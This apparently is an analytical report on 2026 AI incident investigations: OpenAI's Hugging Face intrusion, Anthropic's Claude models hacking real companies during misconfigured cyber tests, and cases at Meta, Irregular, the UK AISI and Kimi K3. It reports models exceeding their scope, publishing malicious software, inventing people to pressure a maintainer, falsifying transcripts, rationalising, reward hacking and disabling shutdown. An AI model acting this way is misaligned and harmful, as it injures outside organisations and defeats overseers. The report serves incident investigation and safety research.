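| Running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team used for analysis, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90 percent of activity on the main board in one week |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
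| AI searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, as training was out of scope |
| Ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see what changes | None, as training was out of scope |

The main research model is probably the most serious omission. With access to it, investigators could have repeated the test and changed one condition at a time, such as telling the agents how the scoring really worked or removing the message board, to see whether they still attacked anyone. That would have separated the causes much better than reading transcripts can. OpenAI had good reason to encrypt a model that had just broken into another company, but the model still exists, so supervised tests may still be possible.

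Even METR's full framework would leave out much of what a CAST analysis covers. It is designed for studying what models tend to do, and investigators using it would look for root causes mainly in training. A team with all the access listed in the table could finish its work without learning why nobody stopped the run on 27 June. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel concluded from their study of accident manuals that investigators find what they look for, and that applies here too.

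### The dispute over independence

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately calls the inquiry a "third-party assessment of the model behavior". OpenAI and the investigators also call it independent, which needs more qualification because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, could remove non-public information and decided whether to invite the team back. Its comments on drafts also led the investigators to change their report's emphasis and tone. Emphasis can matter as much as fact in an account of causes, as the difference between "could have" and "should have" in OpenAI's two documents showed.

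The investigators disclosed in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. METR needs access that only the companies can provide. Money was probably a smaller worry, since METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August.

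In September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of taking steps to limit independent accountability (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked whether the company had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

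After the Tempe crash, police used such powers to obtain streaming records that contradicted the test driver's account. Wijk and colleagues could compare some technical details with Hugging Face's published timeline, but they had to rely on OpenAI for most of their evidence.

The terms were still somewhat better than in an earlier METR review of OpenAI's work. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) to OpenAI for review and approval. In 2026 OpenAI's formal power was to remove non-public information, and it had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms. They listed each excluded topic, so their stop rule is easier to see and dispute than OpenAI's.

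A limited inquiry was also better than none, which was a real possibility because OpenAI, as Platformer noted, let the researchers in voluntarily. Without them, the public would have depended mainly on OpenAI's technical report, which Mowshowitz criticised for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. The case against the stolen-answers story would be weaker, and outsiders might not know that agents had falsified their transcripts. The investigators also told OpenAI that its first sets of data were too incomplete for firm conclusions, so OpenAI gave them more.

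Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent". It may be one for sharing evidence, because few companies would let outsiders read more than a thousand unedited transcripts of their models misbehaving. But it would be a poor precedent for explaining incidents if companies learned to call an investigation independent when outsiders studied only the models and the company handled questions about its managers itself.

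METR and Redwood have since examined one subject that the agreement left out. In October, METR reported that an employee from each group had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. The staff decisions of 27 June and 7 July are still left to OpenAI's own review.

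## Anthropic's two explanations of its failed cyber tests

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. On 30 July it attributed them mainly to a badly configured test. By 9 September, after running experiments on the models, it put much more of the blame on their behaviour. Few of the facts about the three cases had changed, so Anthropic had mostly changed its mind about the cause.

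### Four incidents in one contractor's tests

An outside firm, Irregular, built all the tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, as is normal in such tests, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

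A fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. The AI agents Anthropic used for its July search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff noticed the gap while collecting material for a planned review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | Why it went beyond its target | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
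|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not end the task | Took administrator control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the worst run, deleted an account | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
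| Claude Mythos 5 | It decided to publish malicious software for its target to install | Published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where 15 outside systems installed it, then used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

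### The July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic took this view partly because its prompt had given the models false information about the internet, and because a hacking test requires them to attack. Such tests often contain realistic targets, so a company that looked real could have been part of the test. The models left through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also noted that its newest model had stopped without being told to, and cautiously took this as a hopeful sign about later models.

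The point about the open connection is sound, and some press coverage missed it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, but no barrier confined them.

The rest of the argument depended on the models' beliefs, and Anthropic's own account contained evidence against it. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and it continued each time. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account with the registry. Anthropic commented that a human participant going to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer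 just a test. Mythos 5 therefore seems to fail the substitution test on the facts Anthropic published in July.

Anthropic also appealed to "a blameless postmortem culture" and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, though it could easily have blamed Irregular. It listed several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time and reading more of the transcripts. It said both companies could have reviewed the records better.

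A blameless review should still explain how the mistake happened. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular without saying what either side had misunderstood. Members of the US House of Representatives raised possible negligence in a letter of 10 August, published by Rep. Casar's office. In a follow-up letter, also from Casar's office, they asked again whether anyone at either company had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. They complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. Answering it does not require punishing anyone, and a CAST investigator would have to answer it.

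### The revision in August and September

Anthropic changed its account in two steps. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the test had contributed, by giving the models false information about the internet and, in one case, by using a real website's name for a fictional target.

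In the August post, Anthropic also described weaknesses in its own organisation. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Since early April it had been strengthening its security, and it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. "What this work missed was evaluations", it wrote, and above all those run in outside firms' environments. Anthropic had directed the work at its own systems, which left a latent condition that retraining a model would not remove.

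*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, gave the full revision. It named the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it did publish within a week of finding them. The quick notice was useful, but Anthropic could have reported what the models wrote without vouching for it.

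The revision added a cause but kept the original one. Anthropic still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and believes that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. Which cause to call the main one is partly a matter of convention, as it was in the Tempe crash.

Readers could still take either cause from the revised account. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the test supply chain "rather than four independent model failures". The shared contractor explains why all four models had internet access, but not why they used it so differently. A misconfiguration also cannot explain a separate incident, the subject of Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), because the British testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models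 Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written database entry dated 1 September, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments, which is roughly the July explanation.

### Testing whether Mythos 5 believed its own story

Anthropic used five methods to examine the models' reasoning. It analyzed the Mythos 5 incident in the most detail because that incident worried it most.

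The investigators first reread the chain of thought to see how Mythos 5 had responded to each piece of information it received from the outside world. Only three times, or in about 1 percent of cases, did it clearly treat the information as a sign of the real internet. In 72 percent it described what it saw as part of a simulation, and in the rest it did not say whether it was real or simulated. This method is limited because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour.

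The investigators then showed the same pieces of information, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent as evidence of a real system, so Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. But the gap between 1 and 79 percent probably overstates its bias. The investigators asked the copies a direct question, while the original had to raise it unprompted. The copies also lacked the earlier context, presumably including the false statement that there was no internet access. Someone who has been told that everything is simulated has a fairly good reason to interpret ambiguous signs that way.

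Another method was to pause the transcript at different points, ask the model whether its actions could affect real systems, and record the answer. This produced stronger evidence of bias. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88 percent of answers. That figure had fallen close to zero by the time the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been building up. The false statement in the prompt was there throughout, so it does not explain the fall very well.

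Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the investigators described its answer as a private note that no operator would read (27 percent, compared with 13 percent). When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5 "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent.

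These answers are weak evidence of what the model believed earlier. They varied with the wording of the question, and a model questioned in the middle of a task may be forming a view for the first time. They also changed when the software summarised earlier parts of the transcript to shorten it. After one such summary, the share of answers in which the model acknowledged real effects rose from near zero to about 40 percent.

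Resampling tests causes more directly. The investigators chose a point in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times to see whether its actions changed. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. When the investigators added such evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it continued to act outside its sandbox in roughly 45 percent of reruns with or without the evidence.

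This is the most damaging result for the July account, because Mythos 5's actions hardly changed even though what it wrote about whether the systems were real changed a great deal. Its beliefs did matter in the extreme case. When the investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. "Reckless" is a fair word for Mythos 5's behavior, since it seems to have been willing to risk harming real people but mostly unwilling to continue once it had been told plainly that the systems were real.

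Reminders about the limits of the exercise became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the last thing it had read was a message stating that only the named systems were in scope, but in only 40 percent when that message came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model transcripts.

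That complicates the July account's claim that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated what was in scope. A rule given at the start might lose its effect over a run of almost 1,900 actions, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though their instructions limited them to the intended weakness. But the reminders reached Mythos 5 after it had already begun to go wrong, and a clear rule at the outset might have prevented that. Anthropic has not reported rerunning the original test from the beginning with a better prompt, which would be the natural way to check.

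Resampling has other weaknesses. The reruns began from transcripts that already contained the model's earlier bad behaviour, so they partly measured its tendency to continue that behaviour. In longer reruns, another Claude model made up the outside world's replies, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders that staff could only partly check. These weaknesses affect the absolute percentages more than they affect comparisons between two versions of the same transcript.

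The last method was interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity. One tool turns that activity into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), the descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although Mythos 5 had written nothing like that nearby. A different tool found slightly more internal signs of doubt when the model called its environment simulated than at comparable moments. However, the descriptions can be invented, and some have a harmless explanation. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing", which may only mean that it was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own, and they add little to the evidence from resampling.

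### The research model and Opus 4.7

In July, the best evidence for Anthropic's hopeful view was that the internal research model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. Luck played a large part in this. When the investigators reran the transcript from the point where the model had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

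The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly deciding that it was inside a complete replica. In its reasoning, it treated 31 percent of the evidence from this period as pointing to the real internet, while fresh copies of the model treated 66 percent that way. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 percent of reruns. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted when questioned that its reasoning had been partly or fully biased. As with Mythos 5, Anthropic found faint internal signs of rationalisation, in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task.

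What the research model wrote about whether its target was real strongly affected what it did. It always backed off when the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when the statement was that everything was simulated. When they gave it only unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet, it attacked nobody, but then searched for another target that might be simulated. Its strong drive to finish the task seems to have made a convenient mistake more likely.

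When Anthropic added an instruction letting the model end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible, the model always gave up within four turns of its target shutting down. This supports the July account, since it suggests that a simple change to the harness could have prevented the incident. The January case also supports that account. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort after making its target unreachable, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times, and it broke into someone else's machine after the point when the run could have ended. Anthropic has studied that incident less closely than the others and considers it the least worrying.

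Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When investigators asked during the attack whether the target was a real operating company, it answered yes 89 percent of the time. When they asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation, it always conceded that it had none. That question invites a concession, so the answer mainly shows that Opus 4.7 could recognise the problem once somebody raised it. It questioned its permission unprompted in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

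When Opus 4.7 was resampled without edits, it acted against the real company's system in 69 percent of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67 percent). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data without changing anything. A direct prohibition in the user's turn cut the figure to zero. The model therefore responded to evidence about permission, which Anthropic's prompt had left out. But the prompt was not solely to blame, because a competent human tester who found a real company's customer records would have asked somebody before downloading them.

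### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic then investigated why its models reason this way. It found no single root cause, which is consistent with Dekker's view, but it did identify several of its own decisions that probably contributed.

The investigators first checked whether training had rewarded biased reasoning. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes. The rate did not rise during training, as it probably would have if the behaviour had been rewarded. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by noting, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. A model trained mostly in simulations may well learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This could plausibly explain Mythos 5's mistake, but Anthropic has not shown that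 it was the cause.

Many of those episodes came from faulty tasks that had no proper solution. In the August post, Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 its staff were producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks then in use for faults ranging from opportunities for reward hacking to broken instructions. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms. This resembles the pattern Rasmussen described, in which pressure to produce gradually outruns the checks.

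Anthropic tested the effect of such faults by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the variant attacked in 38 percent of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did. This result shows that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of attack, but not how much the smaller number of faults in normal training contributed to the Irregular incidents. Anthropic says only that they may have contributed. OpenAI has reported no comparable experiment on its own training.

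Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early forms of tasks that teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks its way. The other left these tasks out and penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and there was some weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment.

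A later experiment supports that judgment. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The set was probably larger than the one Anthropic had left out, so restoring only the original tasks might have helped less. The penalty for asking questions may also matter, since a model that has learned to ask less might be less inclined to check whether a target is in scope. Anthropic reports no test of this.

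Anthropic's description of this decision handles hindsight well, because it sets out what the staff knew at the time and why the choice seemed reasonable. It also shows that model-focused and systemic accounts are hard to separate neatly. Investigators set out to explain a model's bad reasoning and traced it to the company's decision, after weighing alignment against usability, to choose usability. Anthropic does not say who made the choice or whether a release date was pressing, but it says it will not accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models.

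### Mistakes, misalignment and model forensics

There is a respectable argument for the caution Anthropic showed in July. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues for "model forensics", which means investigating why a model did something harmful. It warns against inferring bad intent from a bad action. It defines an action as misalignment if the AI system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The difference affects the remedy. If a confused model deletes something important, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should prevent a repeat, but a model that means to do harm will look for a way around the filter.

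The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, models that faced deletion blackmailed people, apparently to protect themselves. Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86 to 18 percent when Hopman and colleagues removed a single instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In another, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the behaviour came from ambiguity about which instruction took priority, and that it disappeared when the prompt made this clear.

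The maths example is more convincing than the blackmail one. A single sentence in the prompt explains most of the blackmail, but the model still blackmails people 18 percent of the time without it, so part of the problem is in the model.

The researchers' own investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, shows how the method works. They asked it to add an automatic error check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors that the check looks for, and these blocked the change. In 13 percent of runs, Kimi found a workaround that violated its instructions when it should have fixed the errors, and its chain of thought included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

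The researchers first asked whether the workarounds were a mistake. If Kimi was avoiding work, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and they did. If it sincerely thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when judging the situation as an outsider, but it never did. The researchers then looked for signs that Kimi knew its developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting it to choose the narrower review more often after cheating, but it did not. They concluded that Kimi was being lazy and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they warned that the test might have missed an attempt to hide the cheating.

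In a different task, Kimi had to improve a weaker model's instructions so that the model would solve maths problems better in general. Kimi often copied the practice answers into the instructions, which looked like reward hacking. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it risked doing this. The researchers attributed the copying to poor judgment.

Mistakes and misalignment are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Kimi broke an instruction on purpose, yet the researchers call this laziness. One of their ten benign cases is Claude Mythos Preview, whose overly aggressive actions they attribute to an "overzealous drive" to complete the user's goals. In September, Anthropic cited reckless actions by the same model as an earlier form of the misalignment behind the break-ins. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "misalignment" means, since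 Anthropic includes a harmful disregard for evidence, while the stricter definition requires the model to know it is doing wrong.

By the stricter definition, Opus 4.7 was careless about what it was permitted to do, while the research model's mistake was a biased judgment about what was real. Mythos 5 comes closest to misalignment, because it changed what it wrote when it saw evidence that its target was real, but kept acting the same way. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so the case for misalignment is weaker than it is for OpenAI's agents, which knew that Hugging Face was off limits. Anthropic's word "recklessness" fits a model that carries on despite suspecting it may be doing harm better than either of the two categories does.

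The essay's warning about inferring guilt from a model's actions applies just as much to inferring innocence from what a model wrote, as Anthropic did in July. Anthropic's later experiments are a good example of the forensics that the researchers recommend, and they were possible only because it had kept the transcripts and could still run the models. METR and Redwood Research had no chance to run such experiments on OpenAI's main research model.

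### METR's unfinished inquiry

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and often used its own models to grade the results. METR is supposed to provide an outside check. The agreement Anthropic announced in September covers all four incidents, gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. By early December 2026, METR had not published a report from this inquiry.

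METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

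Good access does not guarantee an informative report. In the November assessment, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. If something similar happened in the incident inquiry, readers would learn what METR thought the causes were but could not judge whether it was right. Readers can better judge the causes of the Mythos 5 incident, because Anthropic has published that transcript.

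METR's permission to talk to Anthropic employees could matter more than the transcripts. Anthropic's experiments explain a good deal about why its models attacked real companies, but neither of its accounts explains why nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed for months that the tests were connected to the internet. METR could not ask that sort of question under its agreement with OpenAI. At Anthropic it can talk to the people who would know, although neither company has said whether the inquiry will cover their decisions.

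## Other 2026 incidents at Meta, Moonshot, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

Irregular, the contractor that built Anthropic's failed cyber tests, was also testing models for other developers, and at least two of them had similar break-ins. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed, separately from its Hugging Face reports, that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Meta reported a similar case the next day. Most accounts of these incidents, and of others that summer at a British government institute and an American start-up, are much shorter than OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and some explain almost nothing.

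### Meta's brief statement

On 5 August, Mann reported for The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company. Meta's public account seems to consist of a few sentences from a spokesperson that day. The spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as quoted on the blog of the software developer Willison (2026). Meta added that the model had exploited a weakness in "a third-party service", according to Shepparton News. One of Mann's unnamed sources said that the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Meta had not publicly confirmed that fuller account, or which model was involved, according to AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*.

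Two days later Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions, which indicated how much information was missing. The senator asked when Meta had noticed the break-in, what instructions the model had, whether its task was solvable, who had approved running it with weaker safeguards, and whether Meta had rerun the model to learn what it was trying to do. A CAST investigator would ask most of the same questions. She requested answers by 7 September. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta also planned to release more information after finishing its review. Neither the answers nor the review appears to be public.

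Meta's statement is therefore close to a pure operator-error account, with Irregular as the operator. In it, Meta announced no change to its own testing or to the model.

### Irregular's account

Irregular started in 2023 as Pattern Labs and has raised $80 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Its own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, focuses on a scenario in which a model plays the assistant of a malicious employee who wants data from a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a little-known real domain, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight". Because the internet connection was open, models sometimes attacked the real domain. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually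 after hundreds of turns.

The company disabled the test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on safe testing.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the post in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said it gave three explanations for the clash of names: somebody made a mistake, the domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after engineers design a test. He argued that Irregular's plan to recheck names before every run directly addresses only the last. That is slightly unfair, since a second check might also catch a name the first missed. His objection to how the company counted incidents is stronger. Irregular had called the public disclosures "not materially separate incidents" because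 they had the same underlying cause, but attacks with the same cause can still be separate. A clash of names also cannot explain why Mythos 5 published malicious software.

The Record wrongly reported that the post did not say whether Irregular had notified the affected third parties. The post says twice that it had. The Record also found nothing new in the post, but one detail, which Irregular mentions only as background, matters a good deal for explaining the cause. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run a set of tests, which involves at least thousands of simulations. That leaves little time to check settings or read logs, and an investigator in Rasmussen's tradition would want to know whether the developers' release dates set this schedule.

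Irregular was also too quick to excuse the models. It wrote that they mainly "believed they were in simulated environments", but in Anthropic's experiments the following month, Claude Opus 4.7 usually answered that its target was a real operating company. Irregular also argued that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model, because most advanced models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is reasonable as a point about skill, but if models from several developers all attacked a real company, the willingness to do so is common, which is more worrying than a fault in one model.

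### Why a shared weakness is hard to see

Each of Irregular's customers searched its own records and reported its own incidents, so none of their reports could show how far the problem extended. Irregular could compare results across customers, but it waited to publish its post until after they had disclosed their incidents. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that an Irregular spokesperson declined to say whether the fault had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The public list of affected developers may therefore be incomplete.

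Separate reports also make the victims hard to count. Irregular wrote that different models had attacked the same real domain, and that this incident involved "a few" of its customers. Some of the victims in the developers' reports are therefore probably the same organisation. Adding up the disclosures would therefore count too many victims and independent failures, and reading only one makes the incident look like a single company's bad luck.

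If anyone had noticed Claude's January break-in at the time, Irregular might have closed the connection for every customer before the incidents that began in April. Babcock & Wilcox was in a similar position after the Davis-Besse incident but did not warn its other customers. Irregular did better. It told OpenAI within a week of Anthropic's first discoveries and mentioned that other labs had related incidents.

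OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular and focused on its procedures and those of other testers. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block the internet by default, verify the block before each test, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the model as it works. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false. These rules are sensible, and several directly address faults in the July incidents, but none requires a tester to tell one developer about a fault it found while working for another. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on notification, and Irregular wants better ways to share information between organisations. Until those exist, another shared fault could stay hidden in the same way.

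### The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

In late July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

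The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the actions and made the incident public the next day.

AISI names causes at several levels. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the permitted scope. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, but had not told them what they must not do with it. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. AISI's practice stayed the same while better models made it unsafe, so this was not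 quite the drift that Rasmussen described.

That admission is more useful than anything in Meta's statement or Irregular's post, because it identifies a decision that somebody could have made differently. It would have been more useful still if AISI had explained who was supposed to review the decision and when.

AISI's figures allow a rough comparison of the models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have been responsible for the other 9 of the 10 runs.

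| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

All the models had internet access, so access alone does not explain why one of them misused it so much more often. That model's tendencies probably account for part of the difference. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in the open. The faulty prompts may also have been spread unevenly among the models, and the weaker models may have lacked the skill to do anything similar.

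AISI is adding live monitoring, controls on internet access, and checks that each task has a solution. It will now require staff to justify internet access each time. It also said it intended to have METR review the incident.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key

The public account of the incident involving Moonshot, a Chinese developer, comes from Frontier Security, an American start-up that was testing how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 model could do defensive security work. The model reached the internet, downloaded the test's answers from GitHub and read them, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). It did not hack anyone. This is a fairly ordinary kind of reward hacking, much less serious than breaking into a company. Moonshot does not appear to have published an explanation.

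Frontier and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about who was at fault when Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives the fullest account, though the article appears to be machine-written and its technical details should be read with some caution. Frontier's chief executive accepted that there was "a leak in the sandbox", but argued that Kimi's use of it suggested the model lacked "the same internal guardrails" as others. Frontier had built the test with Inspect, a free toolkit from AISI, and said it had used what it understood to be the default settings. AISI, which like Frontier had its own work to defend, replied that the fault lay in Frontier's configuration and not in the toolkit.

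Frontier's comparison with other models is weak. Claude and GPT models had open internet connections in Irregular's tests that year, and some used them to break into real organisations. To show that Kimi is worse, Frontier would have to put several models in the same leaky sandbox and count how often each one cheats. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so other researchers with enough computing power could do this too. Frontier's argument about the configuration is better. It wants testing tools to block the internet unless the user deliberately allows it, which would protect testers who misunderstand the settings.

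### Whether misconfigured tests explain the summer

Some news coverage treats all these incidents as the same kind of mistake. A report that Willison quotes compared Meta's "inadvertent error" to the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison fits Irregular's tests but not the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Incident | Source of the main account | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
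| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | They exploited unknown software flaws |
| Irregular's tests | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular | A misconfiguration left the connection open |
| AISI's test | AISI | AISI allowed it on purpose |
| Kimi K3 test | Frontier Security | A gap in the sandbox, with the blame in dispute |

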